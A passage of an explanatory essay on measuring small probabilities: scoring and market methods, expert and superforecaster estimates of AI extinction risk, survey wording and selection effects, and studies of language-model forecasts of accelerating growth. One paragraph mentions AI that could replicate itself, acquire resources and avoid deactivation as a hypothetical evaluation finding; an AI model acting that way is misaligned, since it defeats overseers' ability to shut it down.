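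This requires very large bets when the probability is small. A forecaster with logarithmic utility who believes the probability of a disaster is 0.1% would have to bet so heavily against it that she would lose 95% of her wealth if it happened. If she bet less, her report would fall between 0.1% and 2%.

Armantier and Treich gave two more groups 2,000 francs each to bet on the events, at a return of two or four times the stake. In theory, reports should have stayed at exactly 50% or 25% over a range of probabilities. Reports became less sensitive to the true chance but were not constant, and people bet something even on unlikely events. In real life, the person asking for a forecast usually does not know what the forecaster owns or has insured. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that methods based on how people trade money between outcomes cannot guarantee unbiased beliefs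 when stakes are hidden, even if the utility function is known. Choosing only experts with no stake is not ideal, because they have had less reason to learn about the event.

### Loans that survivors repay

One way to avoid the problem is to settle payments before the catastrophe could happen, or only if it does not. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The person who expects the catastrophe gets the money while it is still useful, and nobody has to collect a payment after the catastrophe.

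The belief we can infer from such a loan depends on the interest rate the borrower could get elsewhere. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed for 13 years at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129, so the bet has a lower expected cost only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 35%. If he could only have borrowed at 5.5% above inflation, he would have owed $200 anyway, and the bet would be attractive at any probability above zero.

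Loans are nearly useless for measuring small probabilities. On a loan from 2026 to 2050, believing the chance of catastrophe is 2% rather than 0.1% changes the acceptable interest rate by only 0.08 percentage points a year. The chance that the borrower will default for ordinary reasons has a much larger effect. The rate also depends on how much people expect money to be worth to them if they survive. Someone who expects AI to make all survivors rich might happily promise to repay a large sum without expecting a catastrophe. If borrowers and lenders both exaggerate the risk, the terms of the loan will reflect their error, although the borrowers will eventually lose money because of it.

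### Paying people to predict other people

The remaining methods pay forecasters according to what other people say, so the payment can arrive within weeks. In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters try to predict another group's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this might encourage accuracy because if every team expects the others to aim for the most accurate answer, that answer is the natural one to converge on.

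*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers became known. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group. This suggests that people do not simply coordinate on a convenient number. But an experiment on questions that resolve soon cannot show whether the method works for a 0.1% chance of extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless recommends it for that purpose, and a large tournament on extinction risks has used it.

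Reciprocal scoring helps with small probabilities because it compares a forecast with another forecast instead of with an outcome of 0 or 1. The payer can therefore measure the error in log-odds, so confusing 0.1% with 2% is no longer a negligible mistake.

However, the method pays her for predicting the other group's answers, and her prediction matches her own belief only if she expects them to agree with her. If she believes 0.1% but expects careful people to say 2%, she should say 2%. Suppose everyone in the other group believes 0.1% but compresses log-odds with a slope of 0.56. They will report 2%, and a forecaster who does not compress will earn the most by reporting 2% too. The close agreement between the groups would then seem to confirm the 2% figure, even though the other group believes 0.1%.

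Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, rather than agreement itself. It is based on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. The method is unrelated to the dice-based correction in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*.

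Suppose 30% of experts say that the chance of a catastrophe is at least 1%, while the average prediction was that 20% would say so. Each expert who gave that answer scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and each who gave the lower answer scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. An expert who believes the chance is at least 1% takes her own opinion as evidence that others share it. She therefore expects it to be more common than others predict, which makes it her best answer.

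Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they start from the same prior beliefs and update them rationally, and that each expects the others to be honest. Under those conditions, an expert has no reason to exaggerate to seem prudent. But the payment rewards sincerity, so it doesn't correct honest mistakes. If most experts misread the same evidence and believe the probability is 2%, honesty will still be their best strategy, and they will still report 2%.

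### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method that also combines people's information into one forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it gives the event a probability *f*, a forecaster who moved the market from *q* to *r* receives

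*f* × ln(*r*/*q*) + (1 − *f*) × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*))

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, so that everyone else has a judge who knows considerably more than they do.

Someone who moves the market from 2% to 0.1% earns 0.016 units if the final forecast is 0.1%, but loses 0.041 if later forecasters return to 2%. She therefore needs to believe both that 0.1% is right and that later forecasters will recognize her report as good evidence.

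Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The main difficulty is that a forecaster may want to mislead the judge. The payment is higher when both are confident, so exaggerating can increase it if the judge also becomes more certain. A judge who has seen enough independent information will barely react to one exaggerated report. Suppose that no single piece of information can change the odds by more than a factor of nine, and that each is moderately informative (both of their parameters are 0.1). By their formula, 52 later pieces are enough to keep the effect of a misreport on the judge's expected forecast within one percentage point. Keeping it within 0.01 percentage points, which is more relevant to a belief of 0.1%, takes 95 pieces.

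The proof also assumes that the forecasters are risk-neutral, start from the same prior and update it perfectly. The most important assumption is that their private information is independent given the true outcome. Experts on a global catastrophe are unlikely to meet this condition because they read the same papers and talk to each other. Suppose three experts have read the same study, which justifies doubling the odds once. If each treats the others' reports as independent evidence, the market will double the odds three times and raise 0.1% to 0.8%. If their common prior was 2% for no good reason, the method has no outside fact to correct it.

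If everyone repeats the same number whatever they know, the forecast doesn't improve and nobody earns anything. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this a less plausible equilibrium than honesty, which pays more. But someone who wants the published figure to be 2%, perhaps to attract funding, may be willing to lose money pushing it there. In an ordinary prediction market, others could profit by betting against the manipulator and waiting for the outcome. Here they profit only if the final forecaster also rejects the manipulated number.

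Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people, and they describe experimental results for related methods as mixed. They also warn that when outcomes have extreme tails, the probabilities of the rarest ones may be hard to elicit.

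## Why do people and experts give such different numbers for the same small risk?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts of human extinction. Williams counts 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years away. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that combined the two groups, and finally read another combined team's arguments. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

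Experts' final probabilities were much higher than superforecasters', and the public's answers fell in between. The medians below are for events by 2100, and most come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
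|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Their median forecasts of extinction caused by AI did move somewhat, from 6% to 3% among experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

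### Asking for "1 in X"

The organizers later asked the same members of the public the extinction questions again in a different format. They listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

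With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction implies 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance implies about 270. On the log-odds scale, the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million is more than four times as large as the drop from 2% to 0.1%.

Unless people changed their minds between the surveys, at most one of these medians can describe what they believed, and it may not be the lower one. In another version, the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on the list, so 1 in 30 million is hardly a better measure of belief than 2%.

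The second survey both asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages and added examples of rare events. When asked for a percentage, people may choose a number between 1 and 99 because those are the percentages they usually see, while "1 in X" may remind them of lotteries. The examples may have taught people what small probabilities look like, or just given them small numbers to copy. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common events as "1 in X", such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. The examples would be responsible if only the first group's answers fell, and the format would be responsible if only the second group's did.

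Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the correct figure was about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and Karger did not know whether examples help on average, but it shows that examples of rare events do not always push answers down.

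Some people may also use a percentage to express a mood. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that as an optimist she would lean toward a low probability that AI causes extinction, and then gave about 15%. Someone who means "unlikely" by 15% does not have the same belief as someone who worked out 15% from evidence.

It is still unclear how much this affects experts. Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. About a year later, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed the institute's work on improving forecasts of low probabilities as "coming soon". The effect may be smaller in these groups, because experts have thought about the question before and superforecasters are used to small numbers. According to Hadshar, the median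 superforecaster put extinction caused by AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so the percentage format did not stop them from going below 1%. But an effect half as large as the public's, measured in log-odds, would still turn the experts' 3% into about 0.004%.

Wording affects AI researchers' answers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and randomly assigned different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median probability that future advances in AI would cause this was 5%. When the question specified that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is only part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. This inconsistency is tiny compared with the public's, but it is large enough that a difference between 5% and 10% in two surveys is uninformative.

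### How noise produces compression

These results make more sense if people have only a vague impression of a small probability and fill in the rest from somewhere else. Suppose a forecaster's evidence gives her a noisy impression of an event's log-odds. She also has a *default*, the estimate she would make without that evidence. If both her expectations and the noise follow bell curves, her best estimate is a weighted average:

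estimated log-odds = *w* × impression + (1 − *w*) × default

*w* = *V*/(*V* + *N*)

*N* is the variance of the noise, and *V* is how much she expects the log-odds of such events to vary around her default. More noise means a smaller *w*, and so more weight on the default.

This is the earlier equation for compression, now with an explanation for the slope. With a default of 50% and *N* equal to 0.79 × *V*, *w* is 0.56, and an impression of 0.1% becomes an estimate of 2%. If she halved her typical error, *N* would fall to a quarter of its size and her estimate would fall to 0.3%. If she instead had the original noise and a default of 1 in 10,000, she would estimate 0.04%.

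A list of rare events might lower people's default in this way. But the default would need a weight of 83% to explain the whole drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million, even if the default itself fell from 50% to 1 in 10 million. The answers would then reflect very little of what people knew about AI.

*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, 2023) tested this account. Participants valued gambles, updated beliefs and forecast economic variables, and also reported how sure they were of their answers. Those who were less sure gave answers that depended less on the true probabilities and were closer to a middle value. Making the problems harder had the same effect. Enke and Graeber also described gambles with ten possible results instead of two, so that a person with no idea might start from 10% instead of 50%, and people's answers moved down.

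The pattern appears in choices about gambles as well as in stated probabilities, so noise may distort both the beliefs people act on and the numbers they report. If so, someone who says 2% would be accurately reporting a mistaken belief.

Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tested whether the pattern appears even without risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, some containing money. One version paid the contents of a randomly chosen box, so a set with $25 in ten boxes and nothing in the rest was a gamble with a 10% chance of $25. The other version paid the average of all the boxes, so the same set was worth $2.50 for certain. People tended to overvalue the certain payment when few boxes contained money and undervalue it when most did, much as they did with the gambles. Risk preferences cannot explain errors in valuing a certain payment. People who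 made larger errors in the riskless version also showed stronger probability weighting in the gambles.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disputed this interpretation in a published reply, arguing that the similarity came largely from participants who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants who answered the comprehension questions correctly mostly valued the riskless payments accurately, but still showed the usual pattern in gambles. If they are right, confusion explains the riskless results, and something specific to risk still contributes to the pattern in gambles. The objection is reasonable, although excluding people who found the task difficult also excludes those most likely to make mistakes because it is complex. Oprea's experiment is better evidence that mistakes can look like a preference than that they explain every case of probability weighting.

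*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* breaks the effect of noise into three parts. One is the pull toward the default, or more generally toward values that people have learned to expect. Another arises at the ends of the scale, where there is no room for error on one side. Suppose noise is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate of 0.1% by two percentage points. Since nobody can report less than zero, the reports are either 2.1% or 0%, and their average is 1.05%.

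The third part arises because people distinguish probabilities more finely near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Noise of a given size in the brain's signal therefore shifts an estimate more when it pushes toward 50% than when it pushes away. Suppose people believe a risk is 0.1% and are equally likely to overstate or understate the odds by a factor of 20. Half will say about 2% and half will say 0.005%. The average is about 1%, ten times the belief, even though the errors average to zero in log-odds.

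Researchers fitted the model to the answers of 86 people who judged what percentage of dots in a display had a certain color. It fitted better when they used the data to estimate where people were most precise than when they assumed equal precision everywhere. In a new experiment, the displays clustered around two percentages. The model's estimates of people's expectations shifted to match, but people's sensitivity near the ends of the scale stayed the same. This supports the idea that the questions people have just seen can change their default, although people forecasting extinction, unlike those judging dots, have no correct answer in front of them.

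This evidence does not show how strong compression is at 0.1%. Oprea's lowest share of full boxes was 10%, and the payment experiments and racetrack data did not go as low as 0.1% either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there is very little research on whether people forecast rare events accurately, partly because the events seldom happen.

He was more hopeful about asking for frequencies that researchers can look up, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment, and early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others.

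### Could compression explain the gap between the groups?

If experts and superforecasters had the same evidence but experts compressed their probabilities more, a single slope should convert the superforecasters' medians into the experts' medians. A slope of 0.6 comes close. The four AI achievements in the table are from the tournament's short-run questions, and all four happened. The last row is from the institute's 2026 panel and concerns an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

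| Event | Superforecasters | Superforecasters with a slope of 0.6 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war by 2100 | 0.074% | 1.3% | 0.55% |
| AI's score on a mathematics test | 9.3% | 20% | 21.4% |
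| AI's score on a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 18% | 25% |
| AI's score on a reading test | 20.1% | 30% | 43.5% |
| AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Harmful AI event by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 62% |

The last row is the most interesting because it is the only one above 50%. If experts were simply more afraid of AI, they should have given the higher number there too. Compression predicts that they would give the lower one, which they did. But this is a single question, with a different group of forecasters, and the difference is only eight percentage points.

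The experts' higher probabilities were the better forecasts for the four AI achievements, since all four happened. Experts may have expected faster progress because they knew more about AI. On climate technology, experts again expected more change than the superforecasters did, but they were further off. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. An expectation of rapid technological change would explain both results without any compression. The good fit in the table therefore shows only that compression could produce most of the gap.

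Forecasting accuracy so far doesn't show which group to trust on extinction either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. On those questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. It also found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

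Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. Yet the public's extinction estimates fell between those of the two groups, which is a good reason not to treat agreement on a number as evidence of knowledge. Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

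People who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. They might think the world is generally fragile, or they might overstate all small probabilities. Asking the same people about rare events with known frequencies, such as death by lightning, would help to separate these explanations, because a belief that the world is fragile probably wouldn't lead someone to overstate those.

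A later project is better evidence of real disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and came to understand each other's arguments, but barely converged. If the gap came from noisy impressions, that much study should have reduced it.

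The two groups gave similar answers to other questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The skeptics were willing to state high probabilities of disaster, so their 0.12% probably reflects a belief that any disaster would come much later.

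That kind of disagreement is hard to settle with early evidence. The researchers looked for events by 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together, and the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The skeptics said they would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

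### Reputation, jobs and advocacy

Reasons unrelated to the official payment, such as reputation, can also affect the number a forecaster gives. Reputation affects long and short forecasts differently, because a prediction about 2100 will not embarrass its author any time soon. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far away.

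The same pattern could be sincere, because someone who thinks only much more powerful AI could cause extinction would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Even if Karger and colleagues are right, looking for confirming evidence would mostly distort what people believe, rather than lead them to say 2% while believing 0.1%.

The strongest proponents also overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. Reciprocal scoring paid forecasters more for matching what others would say, so this error gave them a direct incentive to report higher numbers. The participants who predicted others best gave lower probabilities for every risk. The institute is testing whether skill at predicting others is a sign of reliability, but the payment rule could create part of the link between that skill and lower probabilities even if neither group is closer to the truth.

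Concern for reputation can also lower people's estimates. One tournament participant, who put extinction caused by AI at 22%, suspected that others saw well-known estimates of about 10% as the extreme position and did not want to seem even stranger. But reputation probably mattered less in the tournament than in public debate. Another participant described the rest of the team as about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". The large gap between the groups persisted even though few participants could gain or lose public standing.

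Employees of AI companies have incentives in both directions: they might play down a risk that could hurt their employer, or exaggerate the power of its products. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a senior researcher's estimate, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. A statement that could damage the speaker's employer is usually more credible than one that helps it, but this one did not contradict Anthropic, whose chief executive had already given a range of 10% to 25%. Measuring the effect of employment would require the same people's private estimates, or their estimates before and after changing jobs.

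Advocates have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, because a 2% chance of extinction is more alarming than a 0.1% chance. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. This is evidence that many experts had a cause, but it doesn't show that they misreported their beliefs, since they may have joined the movement because they already thought the risk was high.

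Hadshar reports that, despite their different forecasts, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. An expert who wanted money for AI safety would have had little need to report 3% to persuade superforecasters who already favored it at 0.38%. A high number might be more useful outside the tournament, where the audience is less interested in existential risk.

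### Who answers the question

Even if every respondent is honest, a survey can mislead when concerned people are more likely to take part. Suppose 800 of 1,000 experts believe a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and the other 200 believe 2%. If 60% of the concerned group respond but only 10% of the others do, the survey will have 120 answers of 2% and 80 answers of 0.1%. Its median will be 2%, although most experts believe 0.1%. Methods for correcting individual reports would not reveal the problem, because each expert reported what they believe.

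A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader argued that spending months on an extinction tournament was a more unusual choice for an expert than for a hobby forecaster, and that experts willing to do it might also be unusually open to arguments about extinction.

Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He also heard from three superforecasters who declined because they did not think the risks were serious, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He was reassured that the experts' estimates were similar to those in earlier studies, but this is only partly reassuring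 because those studies could have attracted the same kinds of people.

Comparing panels shows how much recruitment might affect the estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader panel, which has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked this panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the population, and the median probability by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

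Some of the difference between 25% and those figures comes from asking different questions, because disempowerment need not kill anyone. The 2022 tournament is a closer comparison, since its experts and the new panel were both asked about 10% of the population dying within five years. The tournament's experts gave 12%, which is higher than the new panel's median even assuming rapid progress. AI advanced faster between 2022 and 2026 than either group in the tournament expected, which, if anything, should have raised estimates. Much of the drop is therefore probably due to who was on the panel, although some experts may have become more confident about safety.

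Concern about AI extends beyond safety campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That makes it harder to dismiss high risk estimates as the product of a small, self-selected group. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could reasonably share this policy preference.

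Surveys that seem to ask about the same risk may also define it very differently. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than the death of 10% of humanity. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be over 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance could be much lower. Asking about each risk separately also gives people 24 opportunities to choose a round number like 10%.

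The same set of answers can give very different numbers depending on which average is reported. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. The public's 2% in the tournament was also a median, but it came from college graduates, and the same people's second answer was 1 in 30 million.

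Errors can also enter after people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report that accompanied *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of a new expert panel, after readers noticed a problem with a question about future AI progress. The question asked forecasters what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of events, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for a scenario she thinks has no chance of happening.

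## Are language models' probabilities for rare events systematically wrong?

A language model can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, so researchers can check its probabilities against far more outcomes than they could for a panel of experts. This comparison can reveal errors that run in one direction, but not whether misperception, preference or incentive causes them. On everyday questions, models' probabilities seem too close to 50% in some tests and too extreme in others. When a quantity is growing fast, models' upper estimates can be too low in most cases and absurdly high in the rest.

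### Written probabilities and next-word probabilities

A model produces text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next and then picking one. If it writes "I estimate a 2% chance", the 2% is part of the text. The probability the model assigned to writing "2" at that point is a different quantity, and might have been 40%.

Forecasting studies typically use the probability that the model writes in its answer, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Researchers can also ask the model for a "yes" or "no" and calculate the forecast from the probabilities it gives those two words. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a small model trained on forecasting questions. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1.8% and "no" 88.2%, its forecast is 1.8/(1.8 + 88.2), or 2%. The researchers could not use this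 method with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which does not reveal these probabilities.

Without such training, a next-word probability mostly measures how likely a piece of text is, not how likely an event is. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models that had not gone through post-training. In the hardest comparison, one sentence described an impossible event using a word that suited the topic ("the car was given a parking ticket by the brake"), and the other described an unlikely but possible event (a ticket from "the explorer"). Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. These results don't show what probabilities the models would state if asked how likely each event was.

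### Forecasting growth that may stop

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and then stop. The researchers first tested this on games between computer players in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game about building an empire. No model could have read about how these games turned out. The researchers froze each game at a certain turn, gave the models a long report on the state of the game world, and asked them to forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score at seven later points.

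For each quantity, a model gave five *quantiles*: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile only 10% of the time. Straight lines between the quantiles gave a full probability distribution, which the researchers scored with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and *y* is the actual outcome. The term 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question about the quantity, such as whether it will exceed 500, and a lower total is better.

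The researchers then compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | First of seven points | +0.67 |
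| Strategy game | Last of seven points | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a crash | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
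| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

Each correlation is based on 30 or fewer models, and the 95% confidence interval for the game's last point runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Many of the models are also closely related. But the reversal was stronger when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families (−0.68), and it also appeared among ten OpenAI models alone. The most capable model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so later models could behave differently.

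In the game, the reversal appeared in the four quantities that often fall, though only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. The reversal did not appear in the number of technologies, which cannot fall, or in the overall score.

In the simulated epidemics, models saw 60 unlabeled daily figures from the rising phase, before an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70% and cases fell. In the control, the numbers grew steadily before a similar crash, and more capable models forecast better, even when the crash was permanent. A crash alone therefore does not cause the reversal. Accelerating growth seems to matter because extending a curve that keeps doubling leads to much larger errors after a crash than extending a straight line. The researchers did not test accelerating growth that continued, where the same extrapolation might have been accurate.

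The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had stopped, so those results do not show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence of this because they include all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season, mild or severe. Influenza, which tends to rise less sharply, showed no reversal.

### Size, post-training and knowledge of the subject

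To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each before and after post-training. Each model continued each series of numbers ten times, and the spread of the continuations served as its forecast, so this test relied on next-word probabilities rather than written quantiles. The table shows the errors 210 days ahead in 100 simulated epidemics.

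| Size of Llama 3.1 | Median error before post-training | Median error after | Epidemics where post-training multiplied the error by ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Size and post-training each increased the errors, and the two together increased them much more than either did alone. Even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme cases, the large post-trained model's average error was 3.6 × 10¹⁶ daily infections, although the simulated populations had at most a million people. When growth was steady, post-training never increased an error tenfold at the smaller model size and had almost no effect at the larger one. Meta's post-training combined several steps, so this comparison cannot establish whether its effects came from the choice of training reward or something else.

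Telling models the country and start date of a COVID-19 series changed the correlation between capability and forecasting performance from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models forecast better, though some may have remembered what happened. Naming the subject of the data also helped with house prices and measles, but made no difference for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend might not continue did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

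The models had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each country's economy, the models identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it then extrapolated the trend, and its median estimates were about seven million times too high.

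### Why yes-or-no scoring hid the problem

Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% chance that an outbreak will have 200 cases and a 20% chance that it will have 1,000. Forecaster B gives a 90% chance of 200 cases and a 10% chance of 100,000. The outbreak has 200 cases. If the question was whether there would be more than 500, A's Brier score is 0.2², or 0.04, and B's is 0.1², or 0.01, so B scores four times better. But A's CRPS is 0.04 × 800, or 32, while B's is 0.01 × 99,800, or 998, so B scores 31 times worse.

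The models' forecasts followed this pattern. On yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores (correlation +0.45). Those questions differed from the ones about quantities, so Merrill and colleagues also converted the five-quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of whether each quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that often fall, more capable models did better when these forecasts were scored with the Brier score (+0.50) but worse when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS (−0.51).

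In the measles data, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold the researchers tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, so the losses that reversed the ranking seem to come from forecasts of even larger outbreaks. Scoring forecasts at a single ordinary threshold misses those losses. The researchers recommend using a score that covers the whole range of outcomes, or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

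CRPS is a proper scoring rule, but it multiplies each squared error in probability by the width of the range where the error occurs. It therefore penalizes a mistaken 10% chance of 100,000 cases about a hundred times as much as a mistaken 10% chance of 1,000 cases. This weighting may suit a hospital planner, but it is partly a judgment about which mistakes matter most. The two rankings can both be right because they measure different aspects of the same forecasts.

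### Upper estimates that were usually too low

The paper's calibration check suggests that capable models do not exaggerate the chance of extreme outcomes. The table gives averages across models, and its game figures cover only the four quantities that often fall.

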